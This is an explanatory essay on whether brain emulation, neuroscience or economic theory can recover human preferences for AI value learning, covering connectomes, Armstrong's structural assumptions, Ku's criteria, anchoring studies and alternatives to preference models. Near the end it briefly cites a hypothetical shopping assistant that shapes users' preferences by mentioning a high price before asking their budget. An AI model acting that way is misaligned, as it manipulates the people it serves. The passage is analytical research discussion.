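Electrodes sample a small part of the brain, and scanners average the activity of many neurons. A complete working model of someone's brain would have neither limitation. It would reproduce the person's mistakes, cravings and second thoughts without anyone having to write them into a choice model by hand.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulations from emulations. A simulation reproduces the brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the brain, at a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the author's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation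 would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By this definition Centaur, the language model trained on choices in psychology experiments, is a simulation.

### What an emulation needs

A model of the whole brain first requires a *connectome*, a map of every neuron and every *synapse* (the junction where one neuron signals to another). Researchers preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes.

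The wiring map shows which cells connect but little about what the connections do. Modellers need to know which chemical messengers each cell uses, whether it excites or inhibits the cells it connects to, and how strongly. They also need recordings from living brains to set the remaining parameters and check the result. The model needs a real or virtual body and surroundings too, because without senses or muscles it would have no options to choose between.

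Research on the worm *C. elegans* shows why knowing a brain's wiring is not enough to model it. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986, but nobody has yet reproduced its full range of behaviour. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating cells with light and watching the others. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

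Many settings of a model's parameters produce the same activity, so recordings of a brain can't identify the right one, even when the connectome is known. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers have to intervene, for instance by switching particular cells on and off with light. This requires genetically modifying the cells, so it can't be used in people for now.

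### From worms to people

The table summarises their account of four species in 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped, synapse by synapse | Neurons recorded at once | What the models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All, in several animals | About half | Zigzag crawling and simple sensing |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
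| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million, slowly | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 per probe | The right number of cells, with estimated wiring |

The fly model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, covers over 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The researchers fitted only the strength of a synapse, which they set so that sugar on the fly's taste cells would produce a strong signal to extend its feeding tube. With only that number fitted, the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. But it omits most of the chemistry that adjusts a brain's state. For example, it treats dopamine as one more signal that excites the next cell. A hungry fly and a full one have much the same wiring, so a model like this would probably miss the difference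 between them, and a system that learns preferences needs to detect that kind of difference.

Most of the news since then has been about flies. The start-up Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a virtual body and reported several behaviours, but the company had not released the part that links brain and body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games.

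In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reports that, of these demonstrations, most of those with available code did not run all the way from sensation to movement. The fly in the title had been trained heavily on one music track, failed on others and made little use of what it saw. A video of a brain model doing something is therefore weak evidence that the brain's wiring produced the behaviour, let alone that the fly wanted to do it.

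Modeling larger brains is a problem of money as well as science. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. The cost of correction is already falling. Zanichelli and colleagues describe software that made correction 84 times as fast on good images. The same saving across a whole mouse brain would reduce the $7–21 billion to roughly $80–250 million. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons, and imaging one within a decade would take around 30,000 electron microscopes. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". AI that automates more of the work could shorten that time.

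Mapping a brain this way also destroys it, so an assistant cannot use this method to find out what the tea drinker would like for breakfast. It could use a map of somebody else's brain, but people's tastes presumably depend on details that differ from one brain to the next. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses.

### The price of a simulated choice

Supercomputers can already simulate networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. In the largest simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Lu and colleagues ran 86 billion simple neurons with 47.8 trillion connections on 14,012 graphics processors. They estimated the wiring from brain scans and tuned the model to match one kind of scan. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain.

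Even if such a network were an accurate copy of the tea drinker, an observer could not read the 73% directly from it. The observer would have to run the copy through the same morning repeatedly and count the orders. A hundred runs would give the figure to within about 9 percentage points. If each decision takes ten seconds, doing this for 1,000 different situations would require simulating a million seconds, or about 12 days. At the speeds Lu and colleagues achieved, this would take between two and four years. At an assumed price of $2 per processor per hour, it would cost between $500 million and $925 million. A laptop can calculate 1,000 such probabilities from the Boltzmann rule in less than a second.

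Using the network in Bayes' rule would be even harder, because an emulation has no separate reward function that a learner could replace with a candidate. The preferences are encoded somewhere in its connections, so a learner that starts with a generic human brain has to search for the changes that would make it match a particular person's. Testing 100,000 candidate sets of changes on a single ten-second decision, with 100 runs each, would take 200 to 380 years, and 100,000 is a tiny number for a network with trillions of connections.

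These prices will fall. The website of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ operations per second). In theory, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips offers ten times that speed, but moving data between the chips is the bottleneck. Programs that update a synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the work by a few orders of magnitude. However, the estimate assumes fairly simple neurons that form no lasting memories. Nobody knows how much detail is enough, and an influential 2008 review gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second.

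Developers could also run the emulation for a while and train a small, fast network to copy its answers. The network would predict what the person does using less compute, but developers would lose the access to causes that made the emulation attractive.

### Source code without labels

Suppose all of these problems were solved, and a learner had a perfect emulation, practical to run, of the canteen customer who takes cake every day. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge the learner might have. *Black-box* knowledge is the customer's policy. *White-box* knowledge is the algorithm that produces the policy, including what each part computes and where it sends the result. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds what the parts mean, such as which holds beliefs and which holds preferences. An emulation provides the first two but not the third, so the learner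 is like a programmer who has a program's complete source code with every name replaced by random letters.

Armstrong illustrates the gap with a diagram. Observations flow into two modules, labelled "beliefs" and "preferences", and both send their results to a third, the "action selector". Without the labels, the diagram doesn't show which of the first two modules is which, since both occupy the same position. A learner could also move the boundaries, shrinking beliefs and preferences to bare wires and counting everything else as the action selector. The result is the indifferent planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A preference for simplicity favours this reading because it doesn't require describing where one module ends and the next begins.

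Armstrong proposes adding *structural assumptions* that further specify what counts as a preference. One candidate is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. But thirst comes and goes within an hour, while someone can be wrong about a café's opening hours for years, so a learner that relied on this rule alone might label the thirst a belief and the mistake about opening hours a preference. Armstrong would add many more rules, for example that shouting and a red face indicate anger, or that sudden changes in what people value tend to accompany personal crises. With luck, a few rules would be enough for a machine to work out the rest, but beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled that even a long list would not separate them.

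One reader of the essay asked whether preferences have to be a part of the brain at all. Observers might instead calculate them from many parts, as statisticians calculate inflation from the prices in many shops. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent.

Some evidence suggests that the neural processes behind choice are spread across the brain rather than confined to one place. Ta Nea's *Ανατροπή στη νευροεπιστήμη* (2026), an article in a Greek newspaper, describes recordings by 22 laboratories from over 600,000 neurons in 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel to centre a circle on a screen and earn a drop of sweet water. Activity related to the decision appeared throughout the brain, including in areas that researchers had associated only with movement. The experiment is less informative about wants, because it varied what the mice saw and expected, but the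 reward was always sweet water.

Another reader was more hopeful and gave the example of ice hockey teams, which change ends for the second period. The easiest way to describe the new pattern of play is to say that each team is using the same skills to attack the opposite goal. The reader argued that if separating aims from methods makes behaviour this much easier to describe, the shortest description of a brain might separate them too. Armstrong replied that the question is worth investigating empirically.

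### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and other early home computers. They knew how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected and could record every one of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

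The researchers removed the transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. In some cases, only one of the three games stopped working. The rules of a game are in its program, and the transistor only performs a basic operation that the game relies on, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of other transistors varied with the brightness of the picture on the screen, although they had no direct role in producing it. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

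The same could happen with the canteen customer. If silencing one group of simulated neurons stops the customer from taking cake, those neurons might encode a liking for cake, but they might equally help the customer to recognise cake or lift an arm.

This warning is fair for particular methods, but it applies less to complete access. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who have the same access to artificial neural networks and have learned more from it. In a network that classifies images, they found units that seemed to respond to curves. They confirmed this by showing the network curves at different angles, then built a replacement circuit by hand that reproduced the main findings. The label "curve detector" is convincing because anyone can check whether the picture contains a curve, but there is no similar check for "preference".

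### What the inside of a brain could settle

Access to the inside of a brain would still be very useful, because some desires never affect behaviour. Someone who longs to leave their job but would never do or say anything about it, whatever happened, has the same policy as someone who is content, so a black-box learner cannot tell them apart, even with unlimited data. An emulation of the first person's brain might contain one process that ranks leaving first and another that always suppresses that preference.

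The emulation's structure can also rule out some explanations that fit behaviour perfectly. Suppose it contains one process that ranks fruit above cake, as the customer's friends would expect, and another that adds a pull towards cake whenever cake is in view. The learner could weaken the second process and see whether the emulated customer then takes the fruit. If so, the greedy account, in which the customer ranks cake first, does not match what happens inside the emulation.

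A study of flies shows that interventions of this kind are informative. Cowley and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, filmed 459 pairs of courting flies. They had silenced different types of neuron in different males, covering 23 types that carry visual information to the central brain. They trained a network to predict the males' movements and songs, switching off the matching unit for each silenced type. The network never saw any neural recordings, but its units' responses had a correlation of 35% with those of the real neurons. The match is far from perfect, but it suggests that the network had learned something about the flies' neural activity as well as their behaviour.

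The reversed account, in which the customer wants the opposite of what the friends suppose, is harder to eliminate. In this account, every signal that the friends read as attraction measures how little the customer is repelled. Both accounts fit the same wiring, so somebody has to decide which direction counts as wanting. A learner might use signs of pleasure to decide, but that is another assumption about what preferences are.

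### June Ku's criteria

June Ku has tried to write such assumptions down in full. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) supposes that an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of a person's brain. The AI looks for the decision algorithm that best describes the brain. This algorithm includes beliefs, wants and rules for choosing, and its steps have to correspond to causal processes in the brain. It should also summarise the person's behaviour as briefly as possible and be *charitable*, meaning it makes the person as rational as the other criteria allow.

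The criterion of matching the brain's causes rules out accounts that merge everything into one module. The charity criterion counts against the reversed account, in which the customer works hard to get the worst dessert. Ku also wants the algorithm to include the standards by which people decide what to value, so that the AI can follow those standards when they conflict with an impulse.

Charity can mislead when someone actually makes mistakes. Bob the smoker, for example, looks most rational if he values smoking. Ku's method could reach a different answer if Bob's brain contains a standard by which he rejects the craving, but that depends heavily on how much weight each criterion gets. Nobody can run the method on a real brain because it needs unlimited computation. Its main value is that its assumptions are explicit enough to argue about, and they remain necessary even with a full causal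 model of the brain.

Experiments on an emulation also raise a moral problem that a hyperbolic discounting formula does not. A copy detailed enough to have the tea drinker's wants might also have her feelings, and a learner that studies temptation or fear would have to make it tempted or afraid thousands of times. Mineault is confident that today's virtual flies are not conscious. For more faithful models, Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly.

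### Looking only for the rewards

A less demanding plan is to look for the rewards the brain learns from, without modelling most of the brain. Mineault and colleagues assess several ways of doing this. One is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network ends up most like a brain. If a network that learned to predict the next word resembles the brain's language areas more than any other network does, perhaps those areas are predicting words too.

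The results so far have not identified the brain's objectives. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. The listeners spoke only English, so they were not translating from German. Scores on a standard set of comparisons for vision had also stayed flat for six years, while scores on most other tests of neural networks improved rapidly. Mineault and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy scores and to networks that are too similar to one another. They conclude that a lack of identifiability prevents researchers from recovering the brain's objectives this way, though they hope that tests designed to tell objectives apart would help.

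A second approach uses dopamine. Many dopamine neurons seem to report a *reward prediction error*, the difference between how well things are going and how well the brain expected them to go:

prediction error = r + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total reward the brain expects from a situation onwards, and γ is the discount factor. If researchers could measure the error and knew V and γ, they could solve for r without inferring it from behaviour.

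The gym example, with −8 for the session, 10 for feeling fit one step later and γ = 0.9, shows what an observer can learn from the signal alone. Suppose the woman's brain has learned to expect a total of 1 from the morning as a whole and 10 from the moment the session ends. The error is −8 + 9 − 1 = 0 when she does the session and 10 − 10 = 0 when she feels fit. If she goes straight to work instead, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. An observer who knew only these errors could correctly conclude that the gym is better for her by 1. They would also need to know V to tell that she finds the session unpleasant and enjoys the after-effect, and so to predict what she would do if a crowded train were likely to spoil the after-effect.

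Mineault and colleagues point out that real dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals, which vary with the animal's internal state and over time. The rewards also differ from those in most IRL models. They come from many separate drives, such as those for food, sleep and affection, and they change over a lifetime. Several also fade as the body gets what it needs, so water is a strong reward only to a thirsty person.

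The best evidence that a brain can learn new rewards comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note comes out better than expected and go quiet when one comes out worse, even though the bird gets no food for singing well. Human tastes in music or manners might develop in a similar way, with an old reward system responding to learned standards. If so, a map of the innate rewards would leave out much of what adults care about.

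### Drives are not values

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay accept that innate rewards explain only part of what people value. In their account, which Mineault and colleagues summarise, human values combine three things: values that people share with other mammals, human powers of thought, and the products of social and cultural history. The first is the easiest to study, because researchers can compare species and experiment on animals. The other two may account for most of what people disagree about. For example, knowing that mammals care for their young does not show how much a particular parent would pay for piano lessons.

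The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further and thinks the adult cortex is the wrong place to look. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and by a rough estimate makes up 96% of the brain, and a *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts out knowing nothing and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem is largely fixed by the genes and supplies the rewards that guide this learning. Byrnes argues that the adult cortex is too complicated to understand directly, but that the circuits that shaped it may be fairly simple. He proposes that researchers work out how those circuits give rise to social and moral feelings, edit the list of drives, and build the result into AI.

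This avoids searching billions of interconnected cells for labels, and it is much more feasible than emulating a whole person because the target is smaller. But it wouldn't show what a particular person wants. Siblings have similar innate drives and can still disagree about religion, money and whether to have children, because they have had different experiences. A machine with human drives and its own experiences would also develop its own values. If it had a drive for company, it would want company for itself, and it would still have to find out how much company the tea drinker wants.

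The editing also needs a standard for what to remove. Few people would object to leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power, as Mineault and colleagues would, but other cases, such as anger at injustice, are less clear. Such anger may depend on some of the same circuits as ordinary aggression, and findings from neuroscience are not enough to decide whether an AI would be better without that anger.

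Knowledge of human drives would be most useful for suggesting hypotheses to a machine that infers preferences. A learner with information about how strongly mammals bond with their parents might include the possibility that the boy searching the kitchen wanted the candy bar for his mother, even if nobody had put that goal on its list of possible goals. It would still have to watch what he did with the candy bar, or ask him, to find out whether that was true.

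## What if people have no settled preferences to find?

Every method described so far treats a person's choices as the product of a reward function and some errors, and tries to recover the reward by correcting for the errors. This assumes that there was a reward function to begin with. The case against that assumption runs as follows:

1. To infer what someone wants from imperfect choices, a learner has to assume that a stable reward function lies behind the imperfections.
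2. People's choices shift with the wording of a question, the order of the options and numbers that have nothing to do with either.
3. To correct for such a shift, the learner has to know which of the conflicting choices shows what the person wants, and often nothing about the person settles this.
4. So there may be no reward function at the psychological level for a choice model to recover.

There is good evidence that irrelevant details change people's choices, but it is much less certain how often this means that people have no settled preferences for a learner to find.

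### What is a keyboard worth?

The anchoring study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite is evidence that people may lack settled preferences. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The table shows the average maximum price for students with low, middling and high digits.

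| Product | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $13.45 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $29.27 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $12.55 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $18.09 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $15.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $12.45 | $20.64 |

The digits carried no information about the products, yet students with the highest digits would pay two to three and a half times as much as those with the lowest. But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. A learner could safely infer those rankings, but not whether to buy a student the keyboard for $30. That price would seem a bargain to a student with high digits, but it is almost twice what one with low digits would pay.

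The correlations between digits and prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, so the digits account for about 10 to 27% of the variation in what students would pay. The rest may include lasting differences in taste, so the experiment shows only that stated prices are partly arbitrary.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If their digits are 25, they might agree to buy the average bottle for $25. Asked next about the rare bottle, they will say it is worth more than $25. Their later answers fit the first one, even though the first was arbitrary. A person who remembered every earlier choice and stayed consistent with it would pass the usual tests of rational preference. So even if a learner finds a consistent reward function,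 the person may not have had it before they started choosing.

To test whether the students were swayed only because they knew little about keyboards, the researchers played an unpleasant 30-second sound to 132 people and then asked how much money they would need to hear it again, for various lengths of time. Some had first considered, hypothetically, whether they would do it for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Everyone knew exactly what the sound was like, and more experience of it did not reduce the effect. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports cases in which people who had sampled an experience had no settled sense of whether it was good or bad.

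According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers hold the middle view that people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of choice. That seems right for the tea drinker, who has had thousands of mornings to learn what they like. It is less reassuring for choices such as a career or a cancer treatment, which most people make only a few times and where they would most want good advice.

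### The rational agent inside the shell

In a 1990 experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just received the mug, and were deciding whether to sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational. But Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Similarly, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, but that doesn't make the healthy snack the right choice.

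Many economists respond by trying to work out what people would have chosen without their errors, an approach Infante and colleagues call *preference purification*. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the distorted probabilities and the extra weight on losses, and acts on what remains. A learner with a model of biases would proceed the same way.

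Infante and colleagues argue that the method imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have described the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. In their example, Joe's choice of food in a cafeteria depends on how prominently the staff display it. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. If SuperReasoner would be just as drawn to a cream cake at the front of the counter, removing Joe's limitations would not reveal a preference that is independent of the display.

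The inner agent closely resembles the reward function in inverse reinforcement learning, and the planner's biases resemble the shell around it. The criticism applies to some kinds of error more than others. Someone walking to a closed café would turn round if they learned that it was closed, so we can correct their belief without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues also accept that people who buy exactly the same energy on a more expensive tariff are making a mistake. Both mistakes can be judged by a standard outside the person's own inconsistent choices, which the mug example lacks.

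### Preferences without an inner agent

Defenders of preferences can argue that a preference might be a real pattern in what someone does, as in Dennett's intentional stance, and need not be a part of the brain. A person can likewise have a strong accent although no part of their brain is the accent. In *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, Ross (2025) argues that this view offers the best defence of the core method of mainstream microeconomics. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, Harrison and Ross (2023) propose a quantitative version for judging how well off people are. Armstrong takes a less realist view in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, arguing that people's instinctive interpretations of one another largely agree, so a preference feels like a fact about the world when it is really an interpretation.

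Treating preferences as patterns answers the complaint that nobody has found the inner agent, but a learner still has to find a pattern. In the keyboard experiment, the rankings showed a robust pattern, but the prices depended on the digits. A learner could accurately say that a student prefers the keyboard to the trackball but has no exact price for either. *Reply to Hausman* (2023) recommends attributing preferences only to capture someone's choices in the context of interest, and asking afterwards which mental states explain them. This is sensible for an economist studying one market, but a machine that has to act in a new context needs to know which parts of the pattern will carry over.

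Another defence defines preferences as what people would endorse after reflection. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that these purified preferences need no inner agent if rationality depends on how well a person's attitudes fit together, not on how they reason. But attitudes can usually fit together in several ways. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The two decisions differ only in an 89% chance of $500,000, which both options include in the first and neither includes in the second. Expected utility theory therefore rules out this combination of preferences, but it doesn't determine which one to give up.

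Reflection might settle the matter for a particular person, or it might create a preference that wasn't there before. Consistent answers afterward wouldn't by themselves show which had happened, since the wine buyer's later answers were consistent too.

Infante and colleagues originally criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman, among others, but acknowledged in a reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), Hausman rejects purified preferences as a standard for correcting people's choices, because behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find no consensus on how to make such inferences, and argue that theorists must state which values they are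 relying on. Those values play the same role as Armstrong's normative assumptions.

### Looking for values instead

If preferences are made on the spot, a learner might do better to look for whatever people make them from. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that values are mental concepts that have acquired good or bad feelings because they summarize situations in which the person was rewarded or hurt. Sotala suggests that the brain stores the reward it expects from a situation at least partly as feelings. Someone who is attacked in a particular street may come to dread walking there, much as a learning program lowers the value it assigns to situations that lead to a bad one.

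Sotala mainly objects that preferences leave out the reasons behind them, which people need when the world changes. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land. When aircraft arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A record of the old preference would have implied that every flight was trespassing. A model of why people cared about owning land might have predicted that they would lose little by giving up control of the sky.

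The definition gives researchers something to look for in the mind, but Sotala admits that it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. It also focuses on liking rather than wanting because of an intuition that liking matters more, which is another normative assumption. Values defined this way can also conflict. Sotala would have the machine predict how the person would resolve the conflict, but notes that the result may depend on which dilemma they consider first, since an intuition overridden in one dilemma may be weaker in the next.

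*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also argues for modeling the reasons behind preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another. Concepts such as honesty, beauty or health help explain why an option is better, but people often can't measure them all on a single scale. One of the paper's examples is a choice between living in a democratic country at the risk of severe poverty and living securely in a country without political freedom.

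The Boltzmann rule can't represent such a conflict. Suppose someone facing this choice leans towards each country half the time. With β = 1, the rule implies that the two are equally good, and that an improvement worth 1 to either would raise the probability of choosing it to 73%. But a person who can't compare freedom with security might remain just as torn after a modest pay rise. This seems to happen in practice. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

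Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs the values against one another as far as they can in that context, and then decides. The weighing can leave two options unranked. In principle, a learner could work backward from choices to values with this model, as with any other model of choice. But choices alone may reveal too little about the concepts involved, so the paper suggests using language models to supply some of the concepts' meaning.

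The paper also questions whether AI should aim to satisfy preferences at all. It recommends that a system instead follow norms suited to its role. Everyone affected should help negotiate those norms. A general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, cares about the user's values as well as their latest request, and won't harm others on the user's behalf. Developers already do something like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

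This changes the purpose of the choice model but does not remove the need for one. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, a good assistant still has to learn what each user wants. It would also need to recognise when a user is torn, which is a psychological judgement.

Later papers have mostly extended the criticism. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so collecting a wider range of them is not enough. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form preferences while talking to a machine, measuring how well it satisfies those preferences can't distinguish a machine that respects its users from one that shapes what they want. For example, a shopping assistant could mention a high price before asking for the user's budget, and then satisfy the resulting preference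 perfectly. Li warns that, in practice, negotiating norms could favour communities that are already well organised, because they are better able to organise the discussions.

### Getting by with a rougher model

Christiano, who posed the easy goal inference problem, is pessimistic about finding a reward function hidden behind behaviour and would rather use the person's own deliberation. The complete table of someone's behaviour includes what they would say after a month of reading, talking to friends and sleeping well. A machine that could predict that answer could act on it without a separate model of errors. It could also go beyond imitating the person's everyday choices, because the person would have had more time and information when giving that answer.

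This approach needs a theory of good deliberation instead of a theory of mistakes. Someone has to decide what the person reads, whom they talk to and when they stop. The machine also has to make predictions about people in conditions nobody has experienced, so there are no data to correct it. Above all, the approach assumes that thinking longer brings people closer to something they would stand by. The anchoring results suggest that an arbitrary early answer could instead shape everything that follows. A partial safeguard would be to run the deliberation many times, from different starting points and in different orders, and trust only the conclusions that most of the runs share.

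A more modest option is to stay within narrow domains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward function is acceptable for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort, as long as the system's reach is also limited. Choosing an energy tariff is even easier, because a program that finds the cheapest one hardly needs a model of choice. In most domains, the designer still has to assume that people's errors are mostly random and that their preferences don't depend much on anything outside the domain. A trip planner that treats a slow route as a mistake will be wrong if the traveller chose it to put off visiting a relative. A reward learned in one context also may not apply in the next, so combining narrow systems doesn't produce a general assistant.

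Designers could also restrict the model to outcomes that almost everyone would reject, such as permanently losing control to a machine. People's opposition to such outcomes is probably much less sensitive to framing than the price they put on a mug. This might prevent the worst errors, but it would not help decide what sort of city to build.

A learner could instead keep several choice models and stay uncertain about which is right. Suppose it gives equal weight to two models, one in which the owner's true value for the mug is $7.12 and one in which it is $3.12. If someone offers $5, selling loses the owner $2.12 under the first model and gains them $1.88 under the second, an average loss of 12 cents, so the learner has good reason to ask before acting. But asking probably won't settle which model is right, because the owner will probably say no if asked whether they would sell the mug for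 $5, and will probably take the money if asked whether they would rather have the mug or $5.

The learner can still act where the models agree, by refusing $2 and accepting $10. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) defends a similar criterion, which Bernheim developed with Rangel. It relies directly on choices, assumes no hidden objectives, and ranks two options only if people's choices between them don't reverse when irrelevant conditions change. Bernheim and Rangel also let economists discard choices made when attention or reasoning was impaired, but neither the buyers nor the sellers of the mug were obviously impaired.

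Uncertainty normally means that one of the possibilities is true and the learner doesn't know which. If the mug has no settled value, the 50% given to each model is a decision about how much each way of asking should count, not the probability that the model is correct, and more data won't improve it. The learner also needs a sensible list of models. If the list includes the reversed account from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, in which people seek what they least want, the models will conflict even on whether to accept $10. Someone has to exclude that account in advance by assuming that people at least tend to pursue what they want.
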